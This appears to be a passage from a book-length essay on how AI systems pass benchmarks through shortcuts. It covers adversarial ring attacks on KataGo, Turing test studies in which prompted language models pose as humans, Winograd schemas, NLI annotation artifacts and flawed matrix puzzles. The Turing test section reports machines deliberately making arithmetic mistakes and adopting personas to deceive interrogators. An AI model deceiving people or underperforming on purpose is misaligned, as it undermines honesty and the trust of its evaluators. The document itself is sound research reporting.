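Wu's proposed explanation is that KataGo's network miscounts the liberties of groups that form a ring. The network was convolutional, a type designed for images, in which information mostly passes between neighbouring points, one step per layer. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a total of three from the east, it passes four to the west. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so the group looks safer than it is. To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included. Large, vulnerable rings probably occur in fewer than one in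 a thousand games, so self-play did little to train it to do this.

Wu tested part of this by editing positions, much as Pfungst had changed what Hans could see. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, KataGo judged the position correctly. When he closed the ring again, the mistake returned. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The differences in activity were concentrated in a few parts of one layer. These tests show that the ring matters, but they don't show that double counting is the reason. Wu put his confidence in the general explanation at a little over 70%.

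### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu began starting a small fraction of KataGo's training games from positions with rings already on the board. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new adversaries against each repaired program, which is a much harder test than replaying the old attack.

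A new adversary using a larger, more oblong ring won 56% of games against the May 2024 KataGo network, even though that network had trained on extra ring positions for about 17 months and examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo gives away two stones in a shape where it would normally capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This "gift attack" beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 positions per move, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

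In each of nine rounds, the researchers also trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move.

Finally, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points. The resulting program reached about the level of top professionals, yet a new ring attack won 78% of games against it at the same search setting, so the local passing of information is probably not the whole cause. Wu's explanation may still be right about convolutional networks, but his point about how rarely rings appear in training seems more important, since it applies to both types of network.

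Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. In games that began with a ring already in place, the original adversary beat a purely convolutional network 70% of the time and the combined one 24%. But they did not train a new adversary against the combined network, and Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against a fixed attack is fairly easy.

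KataGo switched its training to transformers in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. The earlier transformer's losses give little reason to expect the switch to remove the weakness. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges most of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that examples can't cover every combination of ring size, eyes and liberties, and that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them.

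### Did KataGo understand living groups?

These results may mean that KataGo never had the concept of a living group. The rules of capture don't depend on a group's shape, so a player who understands them can apply them to a ring. A novice can learn to defend against the attack after a short explanation, and the variants that defeated each repaired program look almost the same to a person. RobertJasiek asked in the Go forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* how anyone could know that the program had any notion of life and death.

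Wu replied that nobody had proved it, but he had good evidence. KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, and he had watched these predictions as he added eyes or removed liberties. Large errors appeared when he closed a ring, but not when he changed the groups in other ways. A program with no grasp of which groups live could hardly predict ownership this well, let alone beat professionals at a game that depends on it.

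On the other reading, KataGo, like human experts, has a good concept with a rare flaw. Wu points out that rings confuse people at first too, because a ring can survive with eyes that would not keep an ordinary group alive. The comparison with people is also uneven, because nobody can train an opponent for months against a frozen copy of Lee Sedol. Such an opponent might well find positions that he always misjudged.

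The second reading is more accurate for ordinary games, but it makes the flaw sound too human. People who lose to the ring attack can work out what went wrong and avoid its variants, whereas KataGo needed a great many examples and still lost to slightly different rings. It seems to have learned a rule that matches the human concept on nearly every group in normal play but differs on the rest. That rule fits the definition of a shortcut, although it is far more capable than Hans's.

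Unlike Deep Blue, whose weakness lay outside chess, KataGo fails at Go itself, in legal positions that an opponent can bring about on purpose. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Thousands of ordinary games had established the average, and an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo showed how badly it could play.

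## Conversation and pronoun puzzles: the Turing test and Winograd schemas

A program can play superhuman Go without having any knowledge of other subjects. Conversation seemed like a safer test because the other speaker can raise any subject. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing liked the format because questions could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". A machine that could converse well about poetry, chess, arithmetic and the weather would seem to need most of what people know and most of the ways they think.

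But a machine wins the game by imitating a person well, and Turing saw that this can mean hiding an ability. In his sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, saying it never could write poetry, then takes about 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong. He expected a well-programmed machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect answers would expose it.

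*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing meant the imitation game as a thought experiment, and that pioneers such as Minsky and McCarthy never contemplated running it. Others did run it, and some programs did well by avoiding questions or playing a character nobody expected much from.

### Evasion and persona

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, looked for keywords in what the user typed and rearranged the sentence into a reply. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. It played a psychotherapist, who can say very little without seeming odd, and it fooled some people.

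In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 30% of judges that it was human, according to the research site Commonsense Reasoning. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its ignorance and odd English. Its promoters announced that it had passed the Turing test, because Turing had predicted that by about the year 2000, machines would fool interrogators at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

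In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report much more careful experiments, which they first released in 2025. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then judged which was human. If interrogators couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the machine half the time. This format is harder for the machine than a test with only one witness, because the interrogator can compare it with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

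Before each conversation, the researchers gave the language model one of two sets of written instructions, called prompts. The plain prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, served as a control. If interrogators couldn't tell ELIZA from a human, they were probably guessing, and a score of 50% wouldn't show that a model could pass as human.

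| Machine | Chosen as human by undergraduates | Chosen as human by paid online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, so they weren't just guessing. But they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human far more often than they picked the real people it competed against. When the researchers extended the conversations to 15 minutes, interrogators picked the newer GPT-5, with the same persona, in 59% of its games and ELIZA in 17%.

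The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model's knowledge or reasoning ability, so that part of the score measures acting. Jones and Bergen reply that every machine needs some instructions, and that a model can't win by simple tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. They are right that slang wouldn't have been enough for ELIZA to pass. Talking to a suspicious stranger for fifteen minutes takes a real command of language, which no program had when Turing was writing.

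The low scores are harder to defend. GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs, while ELIZA understood nothing, yet interrogators picked each as the human about equally often. The test therefore wasn't measuring the understanding that ELIZA lacks.

The interrogators' accounts help explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Not knowing something was one of the best signs that a witness was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would, which he doesn't think is the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. But it is quite close to Turing's own example, in which the witness gets a sum wrong. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly,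 how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

### A test that allows no evasion

Long before these results, some researchers had given up on conversation as a test. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, complained that the Turing test depends on deception, since a machine has to assume a false identity to answer questions about its height or its parents. They also complained that a program can hide behind jokes and changes of subject. In 2012 they proposed multiple-choice questions about pronouns instead. Their best-known example is a pair of sentences:

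- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big."
- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small."

A contestant has to say what "it" refers to in two sentences: "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big." Nearly everyone answers "the trophy" for the first and "the suitcase" for the second, often without noticing that "it" could refer to either. The grammar is identical, so it can't determine the answer. People seem to rely on knowing that an object has to be smaller than its container. Such a pair is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published the first example in 1972.

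The sentences come in pairs to defeat shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun closest to the pronoun answers "the suitcase" both times, so it gets one right and one wrong. Any other clue in the words the two sentences share also leads to the same answer both times. The challenge uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that relies on such clues should score about 50%.

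The designers tried to ensure that the word that changes didn't reveal the answer by itself. They rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative, because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. They also rejected a sentence in which a race car passes a school bus because it was going "so fast", since people often write about fast race cars. They called the remaining schemas "Google-proof", and wrote that a large collection of English text "would likely not help much", provided the answers weren't on the web. They claimed that doing better than guessing requires working out what is going on.

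Levesque and colleagues expected that a successful system would probably need explicit knowledge of space, time, emotions and so on, and procedures for reasoning with it. If statistical methods worked better, they added, "so be it". In the same paper, they dismissed a test based on reading distorted digits because a program could learn the task from an enormous database without thinking in any full sense. They thought it unlikely that an enormous collection of sentences would let a program resolve pronouns in the same way.

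Douglas Hofstadter had less faith in the test. In February 2011 he emailed Davis, who had found his prediction about chess far-fetched, to warn that the test would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzles but did nothing to address understanding. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) quote the email in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* and concede that he was right.

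Early results suggested that Winograd schemas were nearly Google-proof. The only contest, held in 2016, had a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, taken from existing texts such as children's books because proper schemas are hard to write. The best of six systems got 58% right. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge, but their makers had supplied only what the published examples needed, and the systems did no better than chance on new ones. In 2018 Ali Emami and colleagues used hand-written rules and searches for relevant text to reach 57.1% on the standard set of 273 schema sentences.

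### Scoring sentences by probability

Trinh and Le (2018) got much better results by using text differently in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*. They used a language model, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the words before it. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. For the trophy schema, they compared "because the trophy is too big" with "because the suitcase is too big".

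The model multiplies the probabilities of the words. The opening of the sentence is the same in both versions and cancels out, so only the later words matter. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Next word | After "because the trophy" | After "because the suitcase" |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| too | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| big | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| small | 0.02 | 0.06 |

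For "is too big", the trophy scores 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0024 and the suitcase 0.0015, so the program answers "the trophy". For "is too small", the trophy scores 0.0006 and the suitcase 0.0018, so the program correctly switches to "the suitcase".

These scores leave out the probability of the candidate itself. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.04 to "the trophy" after "because" and 0.01 to "the suitcase". If the program includes these probabilities, the scores for "small" become 0.000024 for the trophy and 0.000018 for the suitcase, and it gets the question wrong because of an estimate the model made before it reached the word that decides the answer. Trinh and Le tried both versions, and scoring only the words after the candidate generally worked better.

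Fourteen language models voting together got 63.7% of the 273 sentences right, while the previous best among the systems the researchers compared was 52.8%. The researchers gave the models no rules about containers or examples of solved schemas, but they did help by training four of the models on nearly a million web documents whose wording overlapped most with the test questions.

Trinh and Le thought their system showed "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". They checked which words most favoured the correct candidate, and in 97 of 133 cases the special word was among the top two. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since in the trophy sentence only three words follow the pronoun. Still, the method goes beyond the simple word-counting that the designers had guarded against. A search engine counts how often "suitcase" and "small" occur together, while a language model can take account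 of the whole sentence, including that something doesn't fit.

### From 64% to 90%

Larger models raised the scores further, and so did fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on examples of a particular task. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's model BERT on schema-like sentences and on text from Wikipedia. The largest jump came that November, when Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on WinoGrande, their benchmark of problems resembling Winograd schemas.

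| Date | Method | Accuracy on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules and searches for text | 57.1% |
| June 2018 | Sentence scoring with 14 language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | Sentence scoring with a larger model, GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on similar sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, far larger, with no fine-tuning | 88.3% |

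People scored 92.1% in a study that used 143 of the schemas. By the end of 2019, about 18 months after Trinh and Le's paper, machines were scoring almost as high.

WinoGrande was meant as a harder replacement for the original schemas. Its makers suspected that systems were already solving those through accidental patterns in the wording, so they filtered the new ones. The filter uses RoBERTa to turn each problem into a list of numbers, then trains many simple classifiers on those numbers, each on a different random subset of the problems, and tests them on problems they haven't seen. Problems that more than three quarters of the classifiers get right probably contain clues that make reasoning unnecessary, and the filter discards the easiest of them. After many rounds, 12,282 problems remained. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on these, compared with 94% for people, and *WinoGrande* (2019) warned that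 existing systems might be getting the right answers for the wrong reasons.

The gap lasted less than two years. By 2021 a system built on Google's model T5 had reached 91.3%. Kocijan and colleagues also found flaws in the filtered problems. In one, the solver must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, but the text already includes the phrases "the round tables" and "the square tablecloths". More seriously, the filter, which was meant to block shortcuts, often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. By the researchers' count, 56% of the remaining problems had no twin, so much of the original protection against shortcuts was lost.

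### What the checks found

Paul Trichelair and colleagues found leftover word associations in 37 of the 273 sentences in the original set. In one of these, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs, not trees, so a program can choose the roof without using the rest of the sentence. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the others would score only about 57%, roughly what systems scored in early 2018 and far below 90%.

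Another check swaps the names. "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset" becomes "Kevin yelled at Jim because he was so upset", and the answer should change from Jim to Kevin. Emami's rule-based system did as well after the swap as before it. Kocijan and colleagues note that the swap could disrupt the neural systems that followed. In those cases, the systems' answers depended partly on the names or their order rather than only on who was upset.

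Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, objected to the scoring. A program that knows why trophies don't fit in suitcases should get both sentences of the pair right, so they gave credit only for complete pairs, which guessing gets right 25% of the time. They also looked for clues with partial-input baselines, systems that see only part of each question. Under the stricter scoring, popular language models with no training on similar sentences did no better than chance. They concluded that most of the apparent progress came from training on the task, and doubted that such training could ever supply all the everyday knowledge people have.

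Lenient scoring can't explain the highest results, though. GPT-3, which had no fine-tuning, would still have answered about 77% of the pairs correctly even if each of its errors had fallen in a different pair. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's analysis doesn't cover this kind of success. GPT-3 may have succeeded because the schemas and their answers had been on the web for years before OpenAI trained it on web text. The designers' claim had depended on systems not being trained on the answers.

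### The designers' verdict

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* carries some weight because Davis and Morgenstern, two of the challenge's three designers, helped write it. They had wanted a test that people found easy, that anyone could mark, and that measured common sense. They say the test met the first two aims but failed to measure common sense. Their mistake, as they describe it, was to assume that if people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine must do so too. It is easy to draw the same inference from Minsky's definition of AI.

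They give other reasons for doubt. A fine-tuned model might use the fact that small things fit in large containers to resolve a pronoun, but be unable to use it for anything else. In tests up to 2022, systems that chose the right answer often couldn't pick out the correct explanation for it. The 273 sentences also cover very little of everyday life. Only one schema deals with what one person believes about another person's beliefs, and hardly any involve crafts or farming.

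All this is good evidence that the test was inadequate, but weaker evidence that the systems had no common sense at all, because a system can have an ability even when its score is poor evidence of it. The distinction hardly matters for the RoBERTa system, which Sakaguchi and colleagues had tuned to fill in one kind of blank, but it matters a good deal for the general-purpose models that came later.

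### Did later models acquire common sense?

Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test might ask a system to read a long document and answer open questions about it, or to carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. They worried that such tests would be hard to mark. Language models now routinely do both tasks. They can also talk for 15 minutes about whatever a stranger brings up, as GPT-5 did in Jones and Bergen's longer experiment, and a system that had learned only tricks for pronouns could do none of these things.

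Translation provides a more direct check. For *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), specialists translated WinoGrande's test questions by hand, changing details where a literal version would have spoiled the puzzle. Models did only slightly worse on the translations than on the English originals. Accidental patterns in English phrasing should mostly disappear in translation, so the models were probably using something less superficial. But some shortcuts would remain, such as the link between anxiety and nerves in one WinoGrande problem, which would help in many languages.

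Other recent results are less favorable to the models. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrased WinoGrande problems, and every model it tested did worse on the new wording, although someone who understood the situation should barely notice the change. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested the sentence probabilities that Trinh and Le's method depends on. Models sometimes gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake", which is impossible, than from "the explorer", which is merely odd. Brakes are more closely associated with cars, and that association outweighed the fact that a brake can't write a ticket. A model might still reject the sentence if asked about it directly, so this result is stronger evidence against sentence scoring than against the model's common sense.

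A puzzle that circulated in early 2026 is closer to ordinary use. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash a short distance away and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (2026), named for the wrong answer, treats such questions as a test of whether models notice unstated constraints. The trophy sentence has a similar constraint, but by 2026 it had appeared in hundreds of articles.

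Later models seem to have a great deal of everyday knowledge and can use it across many tasks, but less dependably than people do. Almost all the evidence for this comes from outside the pronoun tests. On WinoGrande, GPT-4 scored 87.5% after seeing a few examples, below the specialised 2021 system's 91.3%, although GPT-4 could do far more with its knowledge.

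## Inference and matrix puzzles: right answers from leftover clues

The designers of Winograd schemas wrote each sentence with a twin so that the wording wouldn't give the answer away. Larger tests rarely had this protection. Their designers needed many thousands of questions, so they paid people online to write them or had a program generate them, and both methods left unintended patterns.

The usual check for such patterns is a partial-input baseline, which tests a system without showing it a part of the question that ought to matter. If the system still does much better than guessing, the rest of the question must contain clues. Elazar and colleagues also used this check on Winograd schemas. Pfungst made a similar check on Hans the horse when he leaned forward without asking anything.

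### Judging an inference from one sentence

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, A and B, and decides whether A implies B, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" implies that there are animals outdoors, contradicts the claim that the dogs are sitting on a couch, and leaves open whether they are chasing a stick. Many researchers thought this simple format covered most of what understanding a language involves. One of them, Yoav Goldberg, wrote in 2017 that solving the task perfectly "entails human level understanding of language".

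The two most popular datasets were SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs of sentences, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000. Their makers showed online workers a sentence A and asked them to write three versions of B, one for each answer. So each answer is correct about a third of the time, and a system that always gives the most common answer scores about 35%.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on sentence B without the sentence B was supposed to follow from. The classifier used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words that appeared in B, and it got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right.

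The clues came from the workers' habits. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to put "nobody", "no" or "never" in it, or to say that someone is sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. Cats were also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs described in SNLI were of dogs. Workers used vaguer words when they had to write something that must be true, such as "animal" for a dog or "outdoors" for a beach. They added an adjective or a reason when they had to write something that might be true, so these sentences tended to be longer. The example about the dogs contains several of these patterns, and workers may have learned them from it, since it comes from SNLI's own instructions.

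Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets with a neural network. Given only B, the network did clearly better on six of them than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. It scored 69% on SNLI, and on one dataset it beat every published system that used both sentences. But it did no better than chance on a dataset made from pronoun problems much like Winograd schemas, which suggests that writing questions in pairs helps.

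These results show that a system could pass without reading A, but the systems people were praising read both sentences. To see how much those systems relied on the clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test questions into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93% on the first group of SNLI questions and 73% on the second. So the clues had inflated its overall score of 86.5%, but it still did far better than guessing where the usual clues failed. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) supports this reading. It tested systems on questions where sentence A had been edited so that a system looking only at B was bound to fail, and systems that saw both sentences mostly succeeded.

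A low score for a partial-input baseline can also be misleading, because some clues appear only when the two parts are together. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a system that was given B and one word of A. It correctly answered 15% of the SNLI questions that systems given only B had answered incorrectly.

### Word overlap

One such clue is shared words. In MultiNLI's training examples, A usually implies B when every word of B also appears in A. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 examples that fit this rule and 261 that break it, so a system that learned the rule would be right on 89% of them. To find out whether systems had learned it, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that tests three versions of the rule. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs.

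| Shortcut | Sentence A | Sentence B, which doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| A implies anything made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| A implies any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A implies any complete clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy and colleagues trained four systems on MultiNLI. The strongest, BERT, scored 84% on MultiNLI itself. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the rule gave the correct answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got every pair wrong when the subject and object swapped places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

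A score this far below chance is more informative than 50% would have been. A system confused by the sentences would have made mistakes in both directions, but these systems gave the answer the rule predicts. People found HANS fairly hard too. Online workers got 76% right and three linguists 97%, but the workers did equally well whether the rule gave the right or wrong answer, so they weren't following it.

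The researchers then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and most of the systems did very well. The systems might have memorised the sentence patterns, so the researchers withheld some patterns from training and tested on those. BERT did well on some of the withheld patterns but got every example of another wrong. Other experiments had already shown that BERT could tell a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed its errors mainly to MultiNLI, because training on that dataset did little to make BERT use this ability.

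### Arguments and the word "not"

Ivan Habernal and colleagues designed a test that seemed harder to pass without reasoning. Each question contains a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, and the solver has to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The reason supports the claim if other search engines don't redirect to Google, but if they all do, it supports the opposite claim. Because their own systems failed, the designers concluded in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) that the test couldn't be solved by looking at words or phrases alone.

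In Niven and Kao's *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), BERT reached 77% on its best run, three points below people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao found this suspicious, because nobody had given BERT the facts that the arguments depend on, and it had only 1,210 examples to learn from. In 64% of the questions, only one of the two assumptions contained the word "not", and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. Words such as "is" and "are" provided weaker clues. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, it still reached 71%.

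Deleting questions with obvious clues often creates new ones. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, if someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two answers. Niven and Kao instead balanced the clues by adding a copy of each question with the opposite claim, so that "Google is a harmful monopoly" now needs the other assumption. Every word in the assumptions then appears equally often in right and wrong answers. On the balanced test, BERT averaged 50%, which is chance, and its best run reached 53%.

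Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments, which seems right for BERT trained on this dataset. But the experiment can't show how a model would do with better training, and even a network able to judge arguments might have learned the easier rule.

### Raven's matrices

Tests without words can also contain leftover clues. The psychologist John Raven published his Progressive Matrices in 1938 as a test of reasoning that doesn't depend on language. A typical puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. Each row follows the same hidden rules. For instance, the shapes might get darker from left to right while their number stays the same. The solver works out the rules and picks the missing picture from a set of options.

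In 2019 Chi Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, a dataset of 70,000 matrix puzzles, each with eight options. Their program made each wrong option by changing one feature of the right answer. Someone who has missed one rule will therefore find a wrong option that fits all the others, but this method also makes the right answer the option that most resembles the rest.

Suppose the right answer is a large grey pentagon. The table's middle column shows options made by RAVEN's method, and the last column shows a repaired set.

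| Option | RAVEN | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | large black pentagon | small black triangle |
| 2 | small grey pentagon | large grey triangle |
| 3 | large grey triangle | small grey pentagon |
| 4 (correct) | large grey pentagon | large grey pentagon |
| 5 | large grey circle | large black triangle |
| 6 | large white pentagon | small grey triangle |
| 7 | medium grey pentagon | small black pentagon |
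| 8 | large grey square | large black pentagon |

Six of the RAVEN options are large, six are grey and five are pentagons. Only option 4 has all three features, so anyone can find it without looking at the grid by choosing the most common size, shade and shape.

Sheng Hu and colleagues, who reported the flaw in 2020, trained networks on the answer options alone. A standard image network got 72% right. CoPINet, whose design compares the options with one another, got 94%, slightly more than the 91% it had scored when it was also given the grid. Both of CoPINet's scores were higher than the 84% that people had scored on RAVEN.

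Hu and colleagues repaired the test by changing how the program makes the options. It starts with the right answer and makes a copy that differs in one feature, say small instead of large. It then copies both pictures with a second feature changed, and copies all four with a third changed. Of the resulting eight options, half are large and half small, half grey and half black, and half pentagons and half triangles. Each option differs from the others in the same pattern, so comparing them doesn't reveal the right one. On the new dataset, I-RAVEN, the networks that saw only the options scored 12% and 14%, when guessing gives 12.5%. CoPINet's score with the grid visible fell to 46%, so it could learn something about the rules once it had to, but far less than its old score had implied.

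RAVEN itself was faulty, and Hu and colleagues could fix it without changing the grids or the rules behind them. Chess failed as a test in a different way, because Deep Blue's search was a legitimate method of finding good moves.

Also in 2020, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues reached 95% on the repaired puzzles with a network designed to pick out objects, their features and the relations between them. No leftover clue is known to explain this score, but the network had trained on tens of thousands of puzzles from the same generator, while a person can start after a short explanation. General-purpose models later solved many of the puzzles without such training. In 2025 Giacomo Camposampiero and colleagues described the pictures to reasoning models in text, and OpenAI's o3-mini got 87% of I-RAVEN right. It got 17% on a harder version with longer rows, many more possible values, irrelevant features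 and uncertain descriptions. The drop shows that o3-mini's method was fragile, but the harder version also required much more than finding a rule in a clean grid.

### Current models on the inference tests

Developers of large language models rarely report scores on inference tests. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best models of the time scored between 80% and 90% on some of these tests. No model exceeded 70% on the hardest part of ANLI, whose makers had asked people to write questions that would fool strong systems. The researchers also reviewed 40 MultiNLI questions on which the answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been marked wrong, and found all 40 at least somewhat ambiguous. MultiNLI may therefore have been close to saturation, the point at which top scores are too high to separate systems.

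Newer models can still use the old clues. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the sentences and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. If guessing scores 33%, a model that falls from 90% to 67% has kept about 60% of its advantage. The systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%).

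One possible explanation is that the models had memorised MultiNLI, which has been on the web for years. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new questions from Wikipedia text written after the start of September 2026. Some followed MultiNLI's instructions, and others avoided its best-known clues. With the nouns deleted, all eight language models lost less of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style questions, even though they couldn't have seen them before. When the researchers instead deleted the small grammatical words that carry the clues, the difference reversed. This is strong evidence that the clues are responsible. It doesn't show that the models ignore nouns when they are present, and the models do much better on ordinary MultiNLI questions than on ones with words deleted.

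Small models trained on MultiNLI still make the errors that HANS tests for. In *UNMASK* (2026), a small version of BERT scored 52% overall and under 10% on the misleading word-overlap pairs. A method for finding shortcuts and training against them raised the score on those pairs to 54%, though results varied widely between runs. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that LLaMA and Qwen models, after training on a small part of MultiNLI, got 39% and 45% of the misleading HANS pairs right. Building a description of the task's general principles into the training raised these scores to about 48% and 50%. None of these is a leading model, so the results are better evidence about training on MultiNLI than about what current AI can do.

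### Exams without the questions

Multiple-choice exams, which developers still use widely, allow an even starker check, because researchers can hide the question and show only the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone, then tested it on questions it hadn't trained on.

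| Benchmark | Score without the question | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about pictures) | 51% | 10% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder version of MMLU, with ten options instead of four. A language model wrote many of the extra wrong options, and these seem easier to tell from right answers than wrong options written by people. Having language models write the sentences for inference tests, instead of online workers, doesn't solve the problem either, since *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found give-away words in sentences written by models.

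A model that picks the right option without seeing the question isn't always using a shallow trick. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 language models only the options and examined samples of their written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 56% right on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. Some of the reasoning was shallow. On a question about what would best demonstrate a heat-releasing reaction, one model chose the car engine because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got it wrong.

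More often, models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out what the question had been. When a model tried to reconstruct the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But reconstructing a missing science question takes some knowledge of science, so the score models get without the question overstates how much of the exam is faulty.

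### Picture questions without the pictures

The same uncertainty arises when models answer questions about pictures they can't see. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text got 67% of the questions right on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51% on MMMU, which covers university subjects. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two causes. A model may be able to estimate a refrigerator's height without the picture because it knows roughly how tall refrigerators are. Or the answers may follow a pattern, as in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, where the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2.

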